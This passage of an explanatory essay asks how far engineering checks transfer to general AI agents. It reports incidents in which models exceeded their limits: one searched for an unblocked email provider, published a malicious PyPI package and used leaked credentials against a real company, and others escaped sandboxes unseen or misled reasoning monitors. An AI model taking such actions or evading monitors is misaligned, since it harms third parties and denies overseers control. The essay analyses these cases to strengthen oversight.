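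Other explanations mainly persuade. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations persuaded people with no experience of AI in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so these people could barely tell good advice from bad. For people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. They were misled less often but also missed more good advice.

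*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a more modest benefit. Explanations increased the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not help them overrule incorrect advice. Explanations could still be worthwhile if the policy is nearly always right. They do not always increase confidence, however. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations had no effect on people's confidence, but people were more confident when the AI was more certain.

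### Results and the power to intervene

A good record is the most reasonable basis for trusting a policy, and it persuaded the Go professionals and the Stanford helicopter's pilot. But an expert can't tell from an overall success rate when to overrule the policy, and the visual puzzles show that people may not follow a better adviser even when they know its record.

Evidence about the particular case is more useful. In a second experiment with visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated that people would have scored 69.5% if they had accepted the AI's answer whenever it clearly favoured one, and kept their own otherwise. People who saw the AI's probabilities and decided for themselves scored 60.5%, and the AI alone scored 60%. The researchers devised the rule after collecting the answers, so it needs a fresh test. It would also fail if the AI were confidently wrong.

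People are more willing to use a policy if they can intervene. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use a program after seeing it make mistakes, later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect program if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. But being willing to use a policy doesn't mean they can judge when to intervene. An override switch can help a pilot prevent an accident, for example, but the pilot still has to know when to use it.

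Of the three, results have the strongest link to correct reliance when they show how the policy performs in the situation at hand. The link is weaker for explanations and depends on whether the expert can check them. There is little direct evidence that being able to intervene helps people rely on a policy more correctly.

A team deciding whether to adopt a policy could test how well its own experts judge the policy's advice. In a simulator, it would mix correct advice with deliberate faults and record how often the experts accept the correct advice and catch the faults. Some experts would see explanations, some would see the policy's record in similar conditions, and some would have an override. The team could then choose the arrangement that led to the best decisions, even if the experts felt more confident with another.

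## Applying these checks to general AI systems

A team testing its own experts in a simulator can plant faults, score the answers and start again. Most of the earlier checks relied on advantages like these, which are available for Go or a cooling plant but often not for a general AI agent. Such an agent is a language model that uses software tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

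### Six conditions behind the earlier checks

| Condition | Machines and games | Computer-checked proofs | General agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome that testers can score | Lap times, wire length, wins | The checker accepts or rejects the proof | Easy for code with good tests, hard for advice or open-ended research |
| A usable simulator | Exact for Go, approximate for plasma | Unnecessary, because the checker examines the real proof | Imitation websites and networks that leave out much of the real world |
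| A bounded set of actions | 19 coil voltages on TCV | The model only submits text | Almost anything a connected computer can do |
| A fallback | The old cooling rules, a safety pilot | Reject the proof | Stopping the agent, which does not undo what it has already done |
| Failures that end quickly | A crash or a disruption | A rejected proof does no harm | Some go unnoticed for months |
| A policy that does not respond to being tested | Swift and KataGo had no notion of a test | The checker's verdict is the same whatever the model suspects | Often missing |

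Few of the machines met every condition, but engineers could often use one condition to make up for a missing one. The plasma simulators were inaccurate, so engineers kept a conventional controller as a backup. A dogfight leaves a pilot almost no time to step in, so the X-62A's safety trips worked automatically. Agents are harder to check mainly because they can lack several of the conditions at once.

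### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics shows how far checking can go when the conditions hold. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, and a Yam News report on the Millennium Prize problems describe the proof and the committee's decision.

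To use a proof checker such as Lean, an author writes each step of a proof in a formal language. A small core program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the steps before it. The core is simple enough for experts to examine closely, and an argument's persuasiveness does not affect whether it passes. A simple program can therefore check proofs by an author of any ability, even if few people could follow them.

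The checker doesn't test whether the formal statement means what people intended. Suppose someone wants a proof that a bank balance never falls below zero. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so if the author has written the balance as a natural number, the statement is trivially true even if the real balance can go negative. A statement can also be empty because its assumptions contradict each other, which is hard to spot when they depend on dozens of definitions. A tester should also use Lean to list the axioms behind the proof, because an author can add one that makes the proof easier.

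For Yang–Mills theory, experts have to confirm that the formal definition of a quantum field theory is the one physicists mean, and that a trivial theory in which nothing interacts would not satisfy it. They can concentrate on the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof, but they also have to notice what the statement leaves out. Kagan-Kans and Yam News note that the theorem covers only half of a Millennium Prize problem, and that the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. In its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee also objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof, a problem no checker would have detected.

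Much AI mathematics still comes without proofs that a computer can check. The Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers in a large OpenAI release in October 2026 came with computer-checkable code. People have to check the rest by reading them.

### Agents connected to the real world

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the AI company Anthropic describes four cases in which several of the earlier conditions failed together. An outside company had built exercises in which Anthropic's Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a configuration error.

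The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. It registered an account on PyPI, the main public store of Python software, after looking for an email provider that PyPI had not blocked. It then published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

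A score would not have revealed the problem, because a model that found the secret by attacking a real company could still have passed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a related case where an error made a security test impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, which set off an alarm. Both cases resemble the Q\*bert loophole, except that they involved other people's computers.

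The boundary was also much weaker than on the machines. A plasma policy could only set its 19 coil voltages, whatever it had learned. The Claude models' boundary was partly a false sentence in their instructions, which also did not list the systems they were allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, because the name matched and the network could reach it.

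In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, failed, and then broke into outside systems. It had no fallback because it could not stop, and so had no safe state to return to.

These failures also took a long time to discover, whereas a drone crash is obvious without a search of records. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the January incident, and the company found it only in August. It then scanned 481 million records, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as severe.

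During an AISI security test, agents took sustained action against real people. AISI went back a stage, as the engineers in the earlier cases would have done. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest security tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. By October it could resume most of the work.

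### Models that recognise a test

The sixth condition matters most for interpreting test results. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, AISI found that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation. 凤凰网 reports this figure from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

A model may consider that it is being tested without behaving better because of it. But if the possibility of a test might improve its behavior, a clean record is much weaker evidence. By the calculation used for the racing drones, 3,000 runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.1%. If the model suspected a test in 96% of them, only 120 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. Those runs alone put the failure rate below only about 2.5%, and even this assumes that the model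 always mentions its suspicion.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In Anthropic's incidents, the models treated real computers as part of an exercise. A tester therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always a little worse, or always a little better, than test behaviour.

A more useful approach is to change the evidence and see whether the actions change. Anthropic restarted its models partway through the recorded incidents with altered clues. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the clues indicated that nobody had authorised it. Clearer signs that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Like the consistency checks on chess programs, this test can expose a problem without a judge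 who could do the task better.

Anthropic also showed single pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise a real system than the original had been during its task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had given a milder account of the first three incidents. The company later said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs, and it now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness.

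Its simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case has the same problem. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated. The comparison is reasonable evidence that the newer models are less reckless in this test, but the 30% rate is a poor estimate of how often they would do the same to a real company.

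### Weaker judges of stronger systems

When no program can score the result, someone has to judge work they could not have done. Researchers study this by having a deliberately weak judge supervise a stronger system on tasks where the researchers know the right answers.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with training in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured the result by

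gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher),

where the strong ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 72%, the student has recovered 60% of the gap.

Burns and colleagues' best method recovered nearly 80% of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks when a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4. GPT-4 had already learned much of what it needed from text, so the teacher's labels mainly had to indicate the task. But simple training on the labels recovered only about 10% of the gap when the task was predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to how companies train their models. The models in these experiments are now very old, and Burns and colleagues warned that human mistakes may be easier to imitate than a small model's.

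The student in that experiment was not trying to mislead its teacher. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when it is. They had language models of different strengths play games in which one side tries to deceive and the other to catch it, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. The expected score of the weaker player is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400)),

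so a chess player 400 points behind expects to score about 9%. They then estimated how well a chain of overseers could bridge such a gap, with each model, once checked, helping to check a slightly stronger one. With the best arrangement, the estimated success rate was 52% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10% for finding a flaw hidden in a program and 9% for a war game. A chain helps because each gap is smaller, but every link has to hold. Three links that each succeed 80% of the time succeed together only 51% of the time.

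In a debate, two systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose correctly 60% of the time without any help and 88% with debate, while language model judges rose from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Having this evidence to check probably explains part of the judges' gain. That year, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested debate on questions where no text was hidden and the judge was just less able than the debaters. On those questions, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

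*Lying to Chess Players for Alignment* (2023), a proposal on the forum LessWrong, describes a situation closer to that of a person advised by several AI systems. A weak player faces a stronger opponent with help from three advisers who could beat them both. One adviser is honest and the other two want the player to lose, but the player doesn't know who is who. Volunteers published too few games to give a useful success rate, but a player who picks the honest advice 80% of the time would have only about an 11% chance of getting ten critical moves right. In chess, the player can often recognize bad advice within a few moves and identify the liar, but bad advice about a long research project may take much longer to detect.

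The newest results come from tests of *monitors*, AI systems that watch an agent at work and raise an alarm. AISI asked models to escape from a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the least protected sandbox without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, according to 凤凰网, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

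Reading the agent's reasoning should help, but models can now do more without writing their reasoning down. Without showing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Before that, the longest problems a model had solved this way would take a student about six minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less when told they were being monitored.

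Written reasoning can also mislead the monitor. Anthropic ran new monitors on its recorded incidents, and those that read the reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's text led them to classify everything as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour. A plasma policy writes no reasoning that could mislead the sensor that checks it.

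In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might weaken. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning or is hard to hide.

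### A staged limit on capability

OpenAI has proposed applying something like the ladder of stages to the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would loosen as safety methods improved.

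A staged rollout needs a measure of when the next stage begins. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text after *pre-training*, the first phase of its training. A model reads text in *tokens*, pieces about the length of a short word. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next,

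log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N.

Lower scores on OpenAI's test are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, using natural logarithms. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a score of around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's reasoning.

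The stages could come quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the newer rate, models would cross Pachocki's window in about seven weeks instead of eleven months. That is very little time to develop a new kind of monitor, so a limit would matter only if it held back training.

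Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but raised three objections to relying on perplexity, which he called pretraining loss.

First, a limit on loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's level would have let through nearly all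 of the progress between the two models.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could deliberately worsen its model's score without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot this trick but might miss a subtler one.

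Companies' scores can also differ without cheating. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 70. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily provide a shared test text.

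The third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has some evidence that flawed training environments contributed to recent incidents. It may have a commercial interest in a different measure, but the objection is consistent with the AlphaChip results, in which a policy lowered its proxy cost without producing a better chip.

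Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best such models overall. If this also held for the leading companies, which is uncertain, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal as one part of a larger scheme, but warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while they waited. Progress could then jump once the limit loosened or someone broke it.

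Kaplan would also track the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. This is fairly close to OpenAI's position, since Pachocki also asked for other measurements and listed progress outside pre-training among the problems with his own idea. Perplexity could be a useful early warning that it is time to run the other tests, but it is much weaker as the only condition for moving on.

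Enforcement is less developed than the measure. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. That is harsh, because OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its sandbox. But OpenAI can also decide for itself when to resume. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan that partly addresses this problem by giving evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams.

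### Does the engineering record transfer?

The best reason to think these checks apply to general AI systems is that some of them don't depend on understanding the policy. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Such isolation is a hard limit, like those run-time assurance places on aircraft. The filters Anthropic ships with a later public model would also have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

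Engineers also have some experience with test awareness. A pilot knows when an examiner is on board and may fly more carefully, so airlines also analyse data from routine flights. Companies can study their agents' ordinary work in the same way. They can also restore some of the missing conditions by narrowing the agent's job. For example, if an agent can only propose changes to a copy of a program, and the copy must pass tests before anyone uses it, the agent has a bounded set of actions and an easy fallback.

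However, limiting a general agent to a narrow job gives up much of its value. The X-62A's designers could list more than 200 limits because they knew what endangers an aircraft. Nobody has a comparable list for an agent with a browser, a bank card and a week to work. There is also no measure like stopping distance to show how close the agent is to harming someone.

Agents may also look for ways around a limit. When other email providers didn't work, Mythos 5 found the one that did. The helicopter never searched for a gap in its safety switch, and in Go, a separate attacker found KataGo's weakness. If the system under test may do the searching itself, engineers have to design the limit as they would against a capable intruder.

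The record therefore transfers best to general AI systems when a check physically restricts what an agent can reach, or when a simple program can verify the finished work. A low failure rate in tests transfers poorly, because it predicts real failures only if the tests resemble real use and the agent behaves the same way in both. A company with only that evidence is in a weaker position than the plasma teams were, even if it has run a thousand times as many tests.
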